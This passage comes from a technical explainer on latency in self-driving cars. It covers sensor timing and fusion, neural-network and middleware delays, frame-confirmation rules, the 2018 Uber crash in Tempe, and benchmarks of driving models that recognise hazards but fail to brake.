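| Song and colleagues, cars | lidar one frame late | 82.3 | 59.5 |
| Song and colleagues, buses | lidar one frame late | 98.0 | 30.6 |
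| *Benchmarking the Robustness*, all objects | half of lidar frames frozen | 66.9 | 33.4 |
| *Benchmarking the Robustness*, all objects | half of camera frames frozen | 66.9 | 65.9 |
| Fan and colleagues, pedestrians | camera 100 ms late | 28.2 | 6.3 |

Late lidar data greatly harm performance in these tests because most of the programs take an object's position mainly from the lidar. Late camera data made almost no difference to the program that Shahriar and colleagues tested on KITTI or to the one in the frozen-frame test, although the frozen-frame program had gained little from its cameras in the first place.

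Zoox's detector was very sensitive to late camera images, probably because it works from the camera's viewpoint and projects the lidar points onto the image. A program that tracked cars over time also depended on the camera, and Shahriar and colleagues found that delaying the camera by three frames lowered its tracking score by 73%. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames lowered the score by only 1.4%, while random delays lowered it by 60.5%, so uneven delays did much more harm than old data.

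Part of the fall from 84.1 to 9.7 comes from strict scoring. Under KITTI's usual rule, a car counts as found only if the predicted box overlaps the true one by at least 70%. By the overlap formula above, a box for a 4.09 m car fails once it is 0.72 m out of place. At a relative speed of 26 km/h, a car moves that far in one KITTI frame, which lasts about 100 ms. A self-driving car could still brake for a vehicle that its software misplaced by 0.72 m. The result for buses has a different weakness, since Song and colleagues used a small test set.

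Software can recover much of the loss. Fan and colleagues gave their detector the time difference between each lidar or radar point and the image, and added a small amount of deliberately mistimed data to its training. With the camera 100 ms late, the retrained detector scored 26.8 for pedestrians, compared with 6.3 for the original, and its accuracy on well-timed data hardly changed. Ignoring the late camera gave 30.1, so for the original detector an old image was much worse than none. For cyclists, the retrained detector did slightly better with the late image than without it. Fan and colleagues suggest using data that are up to about 150 ms late and discarding anything older.

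*AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how fast everything in the scene is moving. It multiplies each speed by the known time difference between the sensors and shifts the data by the result. When one sensor was half a second late, this improved a combined detection score for moving objects by 16.6% in one detector and 11.9% in another, compared with correcting only for the car's own movement. The method needs accurate timestamps, because an error in the time difference causes an error in the shift.

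### Waiting for the slowest branch

To avoid mixing old and new data, fusion software can hold early data until matching data arrive from the other sensors. The fused result is only as fast as the slowest sensor's processing. If camera processing takes 60 ms and lidar processing takes 90 ms, the camera result waits 30 ms. *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026), which covers a widely used toolkit for robot software, treats this waiting time as a separate source of latency.

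A fixed schedule can make the wait much longer. In the early design of Sony Honda Mobility's production driving computer, the program that merged the detection results ran once every 100 ms and needed results from every branch. If one branch was late, merging had to wait for the next run, so Saito and colleagues gave the worst-case latency as the normal latency plus one full cycle.

The early design had two other faults. The merging program replaced the original timestamps with the time of merging, so the planner no longer knew when the camera had recorded the scene. The detection programs also overloaded one of the computer's two main chips, so the engineers had to move the planner to the other chip, and data took an unpredictable time to cross between them.

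In the new design, one chain of programs has priority and runs entirely on one chip. It goes from the sensors through the main detection network, which combines camera, lidar and radar data, to the planner. The data stay labeled with the front camera's exposure time throughout the chain. The merging program starts as soon as its main inputs with the same label arrive, without waiting for a scheduled slot.

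Sign recognition and a second object detector run on the other chip, and the main chain does not wait for them. The merging program adjusts their results to the exposure time by assuming that each object keeps a constant velocity. If a result gives the position of a car 60 ms before the exposure, and the car is moving at 10 m/s, the program shifts that position forward by 0.6 m. The estimate will be slightly wrong if the car is braking or turning, but the error affects only these secondary results.

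The system took an average of 296 ms from camera shutter to finished plan, within its budget of 350 ms, with a standard deviation of 15 ms. It starts a new pass every 100 ms, so about three are under way at once. Saito and colleagues measured these times in stationary and predefined scenarios. They warn that heavy traffic could increase the variation, and they do not prove an upper limit. They also give no average for the early design, so it is unclear how much time the change saved in normal operation.

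The exposure label also lets a final program compare two plans made from the same camera exposure, one from the modular programs and one from an end-to-end model that runs beside them. The car normally follows the end-to-end plan. If that plan departs from the navigation route or breaks traffic rules, the final program switches to the modular programs' choice of lane.

All of this depends on a timing lock that triggers the cameras and the lidar so that the middle of the exposure coincides with the middle of the scan. The computer then finishes its first stage of image processing by the time the lidar data arrive, so fusion starts immediately.

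Saito and colleagues also ran the system without the lock. The programs then started at irregular times relative to the sensor data, fusion began later, and the delay spread down the chain. Some programs overran their allotted time, and others stopped before finishing. The researchers show only one representative trace and give no figure for the added latency. Designs that merge results afterwards, like the early one, handle such drift better because they can use timestamps to realign the branches.

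## Processing time in neural networks and software

Once a frame reaches the driving computer, neural networks find the objects in it, and other programs track those objects, predict their paths and plan a manoeuvre. Passing data between programs also adds delay. On one full-size research car, this took more than twice as long as the computing itself.

### What sets a network's running time

A neural network turns an image into a list of objects through billions of multiplications and additions. Its running time has two lower limits:

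running time ≥ operations needed / operations per second

running time ≥ data moved / memory bandwidth

Memory bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can read from or write to its memory each second. When memory bandwidth limits a network's speed, a faster processor will not make the network run faster.

The number of operations depends heavily on input resolution. Many vision networks apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so doubling the image's width and height quadruples the work. Some newer networks, called transformers, compare each patch of the image with every other patch, so four times as many patches require sixteen times as many comparisons.

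Shrinking the image reduces processing time but also shortens the distance at which the software can detect objects. At 110 km/h, a car braking at 7 m/s² needs 67 m to stop. At that distance, a child 0.4 m wide appears only about 14 pixels wide to a camera with 1,920 pixels across 45 degrees, and 7 pixels wide if the software halves the resolution. A common compromise is to shrink most of the image but keep full resolution in the middle, where the distant road appears.

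Memory bandwidth matters because a large network does not fit into the small, fast memory on the processor. The chip has to fetch the network's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from separate memory on every pass. Memory bandwidth limits Tesla's older driving computer, HW3, which launched in 2019 and is in about four million cars. In April 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that HW3 could not support driving without supervision and called memory bandwidth "the choke point", according to Tesla North's *Tesla Confirms HW3 Lacks Unsupervised FSD Capability* (2026).

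On 3 December 2026, Musk told shareholders that part of the cause looked like a hardware bug. According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *影响全球约400万辆特斯拉汽车，马斯克承认HW3硬件有缺陷* (2026), Tesla designed HW3 to have about a third of the bandwidth of its successor, AI4, but the effective figure is about an eighth. Musk blamed an outside supplier's component design in the chip's network controller. Tesla's published figures are 68 GB a second for HW3 and 224 GB a second for AI4. The outlet calculated an effective bandwidth of 28 GB a second for HW3 by taking an eighth of AI4's figure.

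If a network has a billion one-byte weights, reading them once takes 4.5 ms at 224 GB a second, 15 ms at 68 GB a second and 36 ms at 28 GB a second. The last figure is longer than the 33 ms between frames of a 30 Hz camera. Older Teslas don't necessarily react more slowly, because engineers can give them a smaller network that runs just as fast but recognises less. Even AI4 will not have bandwidth to spare indefinitely. Electrek (2026) reported in April that a planned AI4 Plus would increase bandwidth further and double the memory to 64 GB.

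Data centres work around the bandwidth limit by processing many inputs together, so that the chip reads each weight only once per batch. A car can batch the images from its several cameras, but waiting to collect successive frames would add delay. According to Waymo's August 2026 account of its computer, the company's custom chips together perform more than 1,000 trillion operations a second. Waymo designed them alongside its sensors and software, partly to make better use of that capacity in small batches. It also uses quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the data to move but introduces small rounding errors.

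Besides arithmetic and memory traffic, running time includes the time a processor takes to launch each operation on the graphics chip, and for small networks these launches add up. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Planning*, timed a small control network on a desktop computer. Its cycle took 4.8 ms when the computer launched the operations separately and 3.8 ms when it submitted them as one prepared sequence. They also tested a conventional controller that simulates 1,024 possible manoeuvres before each command. The complete driving cycle took 45 ms with that controller on the main processor and 81 ms with it on the much more powerful graphics chip, probably because each simulated manoeuvre consists of many short steps that must run in sequence, which leaves most of the graphics chip idle.

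Networks also have to share a chip's processing time. If a sign-recognition network that takes 15 ms has just started when a new frame arrives, an object detector that takes 20 ms may have to wait and finish 35 ms after the frame arrived. Running both at once may not help, because they share memory bandwidth and slow each other down. Detection programs overloaded a chip this way in Sony Honda Mobility's early design.

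Waymo's computer has two halves that normally run in parallel, and either can take over if the other fails. Waymo's description does not make clear whether the halves divide the work or each do all of it. Latency may rise after a failure if they divide the work, but it stays the same if each half does everything. The second design requires twice the hardware the car needs in normal operation.

### Driving models that write before they steer

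Large vision-language models are networks trained on text and images together. A model used for driving can describe a scene in words, such as "a worker is waving traffic around a closed lane," before it chooses a path. Developers hope this will help in situations too rare to appear often in driving data.

A model that reasons in text produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip reads almost all the model's weights from memory again for each token. A model with two billion weights of two bytes each takes up 4 GB. Tesla's AI4 computer can read 224 GB a second, so each token takes at least 18 ms. Forty tokens of reasoning take 0.7 s, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 10 m. Rereading the weights is also why two of the large models that Huang and colleagues timed needed more than a second even on a workstation.

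NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) reports a faster result of 99 ms in road tests, measured from the images entering the model to a finished path. Reading the images and instructions took about 20 ms, and writing 40 tokens of reasoning took 70 ms. The path took only 9 ms because a separate small network produced all its points together. When the model wrote the path token by token, that step took 222 ms and the total rose to 312 ms. The test car used a workstation graphics card with about eight times AI4's memory bandwidth, so the 99 ms figure does not apply to an ordinary car computer. The reasoning was also short, and 200 tokens at the same pace would take 350 ms.

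The usual workaround is to pair a slow model with a fast one. In *DriveVLM* (2024), researchers from Tsinghua University and the carmaker Li Auto used a vision-language model to propose a rough path from time to time and a conventional planner to refine it at a much higher rate. The planner keeps using the latest rough path until a new one arrives.

Pairing a slow model with a fast planner works well for conditions that last several seconds, such as a closed lane, but badly for sudden events, such as a child stepping into the road. If the slow model classified the road as clear one second ago, a car at 50 km/h has since travelled 14 m, so the fast planner must be able to brake despite that classification. In an emergency the car has only the fast model's interpretation of the scene, so the pairing does not make its reaction any better informed.

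### Crowded scenes and the slowest frames

An image network does the same arithmetic for an empty road as for a busy junction, so its running time is fairly steady. The running times of the programs around it are less predictable. A tracking program matches every new detection to the objects it is already tracking, and some prediction programs process every pair of road users to estimate how they will affect one another. With 20 road users there are 190 pairs, and with 200 there are 19,900. Planning also takes longer in busy scenes because more of the candidate paths pass close to an object.

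These delays barely change the average. If a system needs 300 ms for 99 frames out of 100 and one second for the other, the mean is 307 ms. But in the earlier example of a car travelling at 50 km/h with an obstacle 20 m ahead, the car stops 2 m short after a delay of 0.3 s and hits the obstacle at 37 km/h after a delay of 1.0 s. At ten frames a second, a one-in-a-hundred delay occurs every ten seconds on average. Slow frames cluster in crowded scenes, where a pedestrian is also most likely to step out, so they coincide with emergencies more often than they would if they occurred at random.

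A long chain of programs makes a slow frame more likely. If each of five programs is slow on 1% of frames, independently of the others, then at least one program is slow on 4.9% of frames (1 − 0.99⁵). In heavy traffic the delays are not independent, so fewer frames may be slow, but several programs can delay the same frame.

In ten-minute runs of a full-size automated car using Autoware, He and Shi measured an average delay of 522 ms from sensor data to driving decision. One frame in twenty took longer than 789 ms, one in a hundred took longer than 1,037 ms, and the slowest took 1,418 ms. At 64 km/h, the car travels 9.3 m during the average delay and 25 m during the longest. He and Shi do not say what was on the road during the slowest frames, so the effect of traffic on the delay cannot be separated from that of the computer using their data.

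Engineers limit the longest processing times by capping the time or work allowed for each program. A prediction program can handle the nearest 30 road users in full and treat the rest more simply, and a planner can return the best path it has found when its time runs out. Both methods carry a risk. For example, the road user who poses the most danger may be ranked thirty-first and get only the simpler treatment. Ranking by distance alone would put a nearby parked car ahead of a motorcycle approaching fast from farther away, so the program needs to rank by possible time to collision, using speed estimates that may be uncertain.

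Waymo says it has significantly lowered its "pixels-to-actuation" latency at every percentile, including for slow frames. This is a useful interval to improve because it includes time after the software makes its decision. But Waymo's text includes no figure in milliseconds, so outsiders cannot use it to compare Waymo's cars with others.

### When moving data takes longer than computing

The Autoware car's programs run separately and exchange data as messages through ROS 2, a toolkit for robot software. He and Shi timed the messages separately from the work that the programs did on them. Their averages, in milliseconds and rounded, were:

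| Stage | Total | Passing data | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the sensor data | 91 | 76 | 15 |
| Locating the car | 31 | 12 | 19 |
| Perception | 281 | 169 | 112 |
| Planning | 119 | 112 | 7 |
| Whole chain | 522 | 369 | 152 |

Messages account for 71% of the total delay and 94% of the time in planning. Even with an infinitely fast processor for the networks and planners, the car would still have had a delay of 369 ms.

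A message is slow because its data is converted several times on the way. The sending program converts an image into the toolkit's standard format, and the middleware, the software that carries messages, turns that into a string of bytes. The receiving program then reverses both steps. Each conversion copies the data. The car's seven cameras each capture 1,920 × 1,200-pixel images at 42 or more frames a second. At three bytes per pixel, they produce about 2 GB a second before any copying.

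He and Shi's replacement, Sensor-in-Memory, puts each frame into memory that both programs can access, in the form the receiving program needs. Every stream has two slots. The sender writes a new frame into one slot while the other holds the last complete frame, then updates a marker showing which slot is current, so the receiver never reads half a frame. If the receiver is slow, the sender overwrites old frames and the receiver skips them. This suits braking decisions, which need the newest frame far more than a complete set, whereas ordinary message queues try to deliver every frame.

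On a small embedded computer, the new method transferred a low-resolution camera image in 0.25 ms, compared with 3.4 and 4.0 ms for two existing kinds of middleware. He and Shi then switched only the car's positioning program to the new method. Preparing the lidar data and locating the car had together taken 122 ms. Because a new sweep arrived every 100 ms, the program fell behind and produced 7.5 positions a second. With the new method, the two steps took less than 100 ms and the rate rose to 9.5 a second, close to the maximum of 10.

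The often-quoted fall in the average total delay from 522 to 290 ms is a projection. He and Shi calculated it from the measured delay of each link, assuming that every program used the new method. It is plausible, since the one program they did switch sped up as expected, but nobody drove the car with a total delay of 290 ms. By the same projection, the one-in-a-hundred delay would fall by 30%, from 1,037 to about 729 ms. The average would fall by 44%, so the one-in-a-hundred delay would be about 2.5 times the average, up from 2.0 times.

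The method also has drawbacks. It works only between programs on the same computer. Programs reading the data repeatedly check the shared memory for a new frame, which more than doubled the load on the operating system's scheduler when ten programs read one lidar stream. The 71% share comes from one car with an older server processor and a March 2024 version of Autoware. It is probably much smaller in commercial robotaxis, because a company that writes its whole driving system can avoid most of these copies from the start.

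### A slower answer can be a worse one

Researchers traditionally score a detector by comparing its output with the image it received, so a network that takes half a second still gets full marks for locating a cyclist where she was half a second ago. *Towards Streaming Perception* (2020), by Li, Wang and Ramanan of Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a test that compares the detector's latest finished result at each moment with where the objects are at that moment. Slow results lose points because the objects have moved since the image was captured.

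One of the most accurate detectors of the time scored 38.0 out of 100 under the traditional method and 6.2 under the new one. The best choice was a network between the most accurate and the fastest. A faster chip can change which detector is best, and so can the car's speed. At a walking pace, a delay of 200 ms shifts objects by less than 0.3 m, so a slow, accurate network may be best, but it may not be on a fast road, where objects shift further in that time.

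The Carnegie Mellon team also found that a detector can sometimes deliver more current results by waiting for the next frame. Suppose frames arrive every 33 ms and the detector needs 40 ms to process one. If it always starts on the newest frame as soon as it is free, the gap between a frame's arrival and the start of processing grows with each run. At 160 ms, the newest frame is 27 ms old, so its result will be 67 ms old when it is ready at 200 ms. If the detector instead waits 7 ms for the next frame, it finishes at 207 ms with a result only 40 ms old.

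Later work trained detectors to compensate for the delay. In *Real-time Object Detection for Streaming Perception* (2022), Yang, Liu and colleagues started with a detector fast enough to finish before the next frame. Its results were always one frame late, so they trained it on pairs of successive images to predict where each object would be in the next frame. This raised the streaming score by 4.9 points over the same kind of detector without prediction. Sen and colleagues' detector applies the same idea to event cameras.

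A streaming score is a better guide to how a detector will perform on the road than a traditional score, but it averages over all objects in view. Most objects in a typical recording have been visible for a while, and many are parked. A detector can therefore score well and still be slow to detect a pedestrian who has just appeared.

### Predicting objects forward, and where it fails

Driving software can make up for a known delay by moving each object to where it should be by now. The simplest rule, which Sony Honda Mobility's merging program uses for its secondary results, assumes constant velocity. If the object has been accelerating or braking during the delay, the estimate is wrong by

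position error = ½ × acceleration × delay²

For a car braking at 7 m/s², the prediction error is 0.3 m after a delay of 0.3 s, 0.9 m after 0.5 s and 3.5 m after 1 s. Halving the delay cuts the error to a quarter, so prediction is most accurate in systems that already have short delays.

The position error understates the danger when the car in front brakes. Suppose that car was doing 50 km/h and started to brake at 7 m/s² just after the sensors recorded it. Half a second later, the software places it 0.9 m too far ahead and still puts its speed at 50 km/h, though it has slowed to 37 km/h. Even if the software assumes the car will brake hard from this moment on, it will predict a stopping point 7 m too far ahead.

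Pedestrians accelerate less but change direction more abruptly. If someone walking at 1.5 m/s stops at the kerb, the position predicted for 0.3 s later is 0.45 m too far ahead. That position may be in the road, which can make the car brake unnecessarily. Failing to predict that someone will step into the road is worse. A person standing still has no velocity to extrapolate, so the software predicts that they will stay on the pavement until it detects them stepping off. More elaborate networks also use clues such as the way a person is facing and predict better on average, but they cannot detect a movement that began after the last frame.

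Nor can software extrapolate an object that has appeared in only one camera or lidar frame, because a single frame gives no velocity.

### Steering between perception results

A self-driving car's wheel and rotation sensors measure its own motion many times a second, so a controller can correct its steering and speed without waiting for the next perception result from the cameras or lidar. Wang and colleagues tested how much this helps by adding a small control network to DIVA, an end-to-end model, and running the extended model in a driving simulator.

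DIVA stores the last perception result and the planned route. At each control step, 20 times a second, it shifts and rotates the stored route to account for the car's movement since the sensors recorded the scene. The control network then uses the adjusted route, the car's current speed and rate of turn, and the age of the perception data to set the throttle, brake and steering. In training, Wang and colleagues delayed some of the data by 250 or 500 ms so that the network would learn to handle old input. On their desktop computer, perception took about 16 ms and a control-only cycle took 3.8 ms.

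A further test on 52 difficult simulated routes added 0.1 s of latency and ran perception less often than control. When DIVA kept updating its commands between perception results, its driving score, which combines progress along the route with penalties for collisions and other errors, barely changed. When the same network held its last command until the next perception result, the score collapsed at five results a second. At that rate, a held command can be based on data up to 300 ms old before a new one replaces it, which is long enough for the car to drift out of position in a bend.

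Frequent updates also protected a conventional controller from slow perception, so the benefit doesn't depend on DIVA's learned controller. Wang and colleagues ran the conventional controller 20 times a second on the stored perception results, again corrected for the car's movement, and its score stayed close to its normal level. DIVA still drove better overall, scoring 69.3 points against the conventional controller's 60.1 on the same routes without added latency.

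Neither can react to something new. With five perception results a second and 100 ms of latency, a child who steps out just after a frame is captured can be missing from the controller's input for up to 300 ms, however often the controller runs. The test was poorly suited to revealing this weakness, because only 4 of the 52 routes centred on emergency braking, while 36 involved sideways manoeuvres or turns at junctions. A steady score on such routes is good evidence that the car can stay on its path with slow perception, but weak evidence that slow perception is safe around pedestrians. Wang and colleagues have not yet tried the system on a real car, where perception would also have to run on a less powerful computer.

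### Measured totals

The table lists average delays from real vehicles. *(hu)Man vs. Machine* describes the racing car, whose software has to follow a track at speed without having to handle pedestrians or traffic lights.

| Vehicle and year | Measured by | Clock starts | Clock stops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA test car, 2025 | *Alpamayo-R1* | images enter the model | path is finished | 99 ms |
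| PerceptIn shuttle, 2020 | Yu and colleagues | a sensor registers the object | control command is ready | 164 ms |
| Student racing car, 2025 | *(hu)Man vs. Machine* | start of the software chain | end of the software chain | 277 ms |
| Sony Honda Mobility system, 2026 | Saito and colleagues | middle of the camera exposure | plan is finished | 296 ms |
| Automated car with Autoware, 2025 | He and Shi | sensor data enter the software | driving decision is made | 522 ms |

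The order of the rows is not a ranking, because the measurements differ in scope and conditions. Sensing took almost half of the shuttle's 164 ms, but He and Shi left it out of their figure for the Autoware car. Counting from the same point would widen the gap between the two vehicles. NVIDIA's figure covers one model on a workstation card, whereas Sony Honda Mobility's covers camera, lidar and radar processing on a production computer. The shuttle mostly kept to its lane at 20 km/h, and Saito and colleagues measured their system in stationary and predefined scenarios. All five totals exclude the wait for the next frame and the time the brakes need to respond.

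## Deciding that a hazard is real and applying the brakes

A self-driving car that processes each frame in 100 ms can still take half a second or more to start braking for a pedestrian, because its software often waits until it has detected the pedestrian in several frames. Detectors occasionally register objects that are not there, and a car that brakes hard for nothing risks being hit from behind.

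### Waiting for several frames to agree

Suppose the software processes 10 frames a second and brakes only after it has detected an object in three consecutive frames. Even if the detector never misses, the third frame comes 200 ms after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 m in that time.

A missed detection costs more than one frame, because the count starts again from zero. If the detector finds the object in any one frame with probability p, the average number of frames the rule needs is

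(1 − p³) / ((1 − p)p³)

That comes to 3.3 frames when p is 0.95 and 6.4 frames when it is 0.70. The difference is about 0.3 s, in which a car at 50 km/h travels just over 4 m. Small, distant or poorly lit objects and dirt on the sensor all lower p.

The slow cases differ far more than the averages. After ten frames, or one second, fewer than one object in a thousand remains unconfirmed when p is 0.95, compared with about one in seven when p is 0.70.

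The formula assumes that each frame is independent of the last, which is rarely true. A pedestrian half hidden by a parked car is usually still half hidden 100 ms later, so misses come in clusters. The detections between clusters form longer unbroken runs, so the software confirms many objects sooner than the formula predicts, but it confirms a few much later.

The same formula shows why engineers accept the delay. If a detector reports a phantom obstacle in one frame out of 100, a car that brakes on a single detection makes a false stop every 10 seconds on average. Requiring two detections in a row increases the interval to about 17 minutes, and requiring three increases it to 28 hours. The real improvement is smaller, since a reflection that causes one false detection will probably cause another in the next frame.

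A looser rule allows some misses. In *Target Tracking via LiDAR-RADAR Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Racing* (2025), the tracker counts how many of the last few cycles contained a measurement of the object, and passes the object on once the count is high enough. If the threshold is three detections in the last five frames and p is 0.70, this rule confirms 84% of objects within five frames, compared with 55% for three in a row. It also confirms random phantoms about six times as often.

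Recognising obstacles from farther away can save more time than running the detector faster. Sharma, Qiu and Srivastava (2026), in *Cloud Is Closer Than It Appears*, compared two detectors in a driving simulator with a camera running at 10 frames a second. The smaller one ran in 95 ms on a computer suitable for a vehicle. The larger one ran in 29 ms on a remote server, plus a typical network delay of 22 ms, and it detected obstacles almost 20 m earlier. A car at 60 mph travels only 1.2 m in the 44 ms that the larger detector saved, so nearly all of the gain came from recognising the obstacle when it was farther away. Both detectors found small obstacles later than large ones, which puts pedestrians at a disadvantage compared with cars.

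### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 44 mph with an operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software did in the last few seconds before the crash.

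Radar detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, when the car was about 107 m away. At the speed it was traveling, the car would have needed 28 m to stop when braking at 7 m/s². The software kept detecting her until the crash but repeatedly changed how it classified her.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
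| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it |
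| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; emergency recognised, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alarm sounds and a gradual slowdown begins |

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from how objects of its class usually behave. Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded the past positions. Without them it could not detect the woman's motion, so it usually treated her as stationary. When a classification lasted long enough for new positions to accumulate, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

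The software recognised an emergency 4.4 s after the car first detected the pedestrian. By then, avoiding her required harder or more sudden braking than Uber allowed. In such cases the software was designed to hold back the brakes for one second, which Uber called "action suppression". This gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators it had added the delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres.

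By the end of that second, the car could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits. The software was not designed to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact, so it sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph when the operator took the wheel, 0.02 s before impact.

The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking could have helped, but Uber's system switched it off during automated driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of the woman's movement. In the simulations, Volvo's system started braking 1.4 s before the original impact. In 17 variations the slower car gave her time to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

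After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause and changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its classification changed and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. Uber reported no increase in false alarms without the pause, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

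The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road while she looked at her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had enough time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

### Models that recognise a hazard and drive on

Uber's software failed to identify what the woman was doing. Some newer driving models describe a hazard correctly in words but still plan a path through it.

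In November 2026, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues tested this in *ReactBench-AD* by adding hazards to recordings of real drives. They placed a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car where the front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. Each edited scene differed from the original only in the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in the planned path came from the object. They used 3,228 scenes from NAVSIM, a public driving dataset, and 1,045 from an NVIDIA dataset, at speeds of 5 to 40 km/h.

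The team tested six models. Four are vision-language models that also output a driving path: NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive. The other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, are world-action models, which developers build from video generators in the hope that they will predict how a scene unfolds. The table shows how many percentage points higher the share of safe plans was when the model could see the object than when it planned for the original scene. It covers the NAVSIM scenes with the longest warning, two seconds.

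| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |

Excluding scenes where even hard braking could not prevent a collision barely changed the results. The Alpamayo models did better on NVIDIA's scenes, which are closer to their training data, but in the best case 62% of their plans were still unsafe. With a crossing pedestrian in view, about a third of AutoVLA's plans moved by less than 5 cm on average.

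In NVIDIA's scenes, the Alpamayo models usually responded to an added pedestrian by writing that the car should slow down or stop, but most of the paths they then produced did not slow the car enough. Recognition was part of the problem with added cars, because Alpamayo 1.5 described them as stationary only a third of the time.

Training on ordinary driving may make this worse because it includes few emergencies. Over three stages of ReCogDrive's training, its score on a standard driving test rose from 84.1 to 90.8, but at speeds below 20 km/h, its improvement for stationary cars fell from 10.4 percentage points to 3.3.

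Theodoridis and colleagues reduced this weakness fairly easily by briefly training an earlier version of ReCogDrive on edited scenes, with example paths that stopped before the hazard. They also included scenes with the same objects harmlessly off the car's path, so that the model would not learn to brake for every added object. The average improvement across all hazards and warning times rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points, with almost no loss in ordinary driving. The model also braked more often for real vehicles in unedited images.

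ReactBench-AD tests a single plan that each model makes from one moment, so it does not measure reaction time. A model that would brake properly 200 ms later counts as having failed. The added objects are not fully photorealistic, although a standard detector found them in 99.3% of the front-camera images. The benchmark also tests the models alone, whereas a company such as Waymo has a separate layer that checks every path its models generate.

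Letting a driving model update its plan repeatedly does not seem to be enough to make it brake reliably. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) ran Alpamayo 1.5 in simulations reconstructed from real drives, where it could update its plan as it approached a stopped car. In 24 scenes, it had to brake to avoid a collision. It slowed by about 2 m/s compared with the same drive without the hazard, and hit the car in 13 of the 24.

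In related tests, a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly from the model's internal data whether an obstacle was present. But the planned speed depended mostly on how fast the car had recently been moving. Removing that speed history changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. When Cercola and colleagues used the obstacle's exact position to guide the model as it generated a path, this eliminated the collisions in the 24 scenes. A real car would first have to estimate that position from its sensors.

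### Braking when there is no need

A car that brakes too readily endangers the people behind it. Suppose a driver follows 10 m behind a self-driving car, both at 50 km/h, and the self-driving car brakes at 7 m/s². If the driver can brake equally hard, they must react within 0.72 s to avoid a collision, which is barely longer than a typical human reaction time. If the self-driving car brakes at only 3 m/s², the driver has almost 2 s to react.

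One possible compromise is for the car to brake gently after the first detection and fully once later frames confirm the hazard. At 50 km/h, braking at 3 m/s² during a 200 ms wait would shorten the stopping distance by 1.2 m. Full braking from the first frame would shorten it by 2.8 m, but the car would also brake hard for every momentary false detection.

Unnecessary braking has injured people. In May 2024, the US road-safety regulator NHTSA began investigating sudden braking by Zoox's vehicles. Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025) reports that the braking led to two rear-end collisions in which motorcyclists were hurt. The investigation ended with a recall of 258 driving systems in March 2025, after Zoox had updated the software.

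The recall notice from NHTSA (2025) gives two examples of what could trigger the braking: a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind, and a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk. In both cases, the software detected a real road user but wrongly determined that it had to brake, so waiting for more frames would not necessarily have helped. Braking hard in front of a fast-approaching motorcycle also leaves its rider very little time to react.

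Some investigations end without a recall. Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that the regulator closed the Tesla investigation in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low.

Rear-end crashes were common among Uber's test cars too. According to the NTSB, the cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting the Tempe crash. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many followed unnecessary braking, but these rear-end crashes help explain why Uber worried about false alarms.

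### Emergency paths around the main software

The radar and sonar path on PerceptIn's shuttle takes 30 ms, compared with at least 149 ms for the normal path, because it skips most of the decision-making. It reacts only to the distance of the nearest object ahead, and it overrides the normal commands. Yu and colleagues calculate that it lets the shuttle avoid objects as close as 4.1 m, instead of 5 m.

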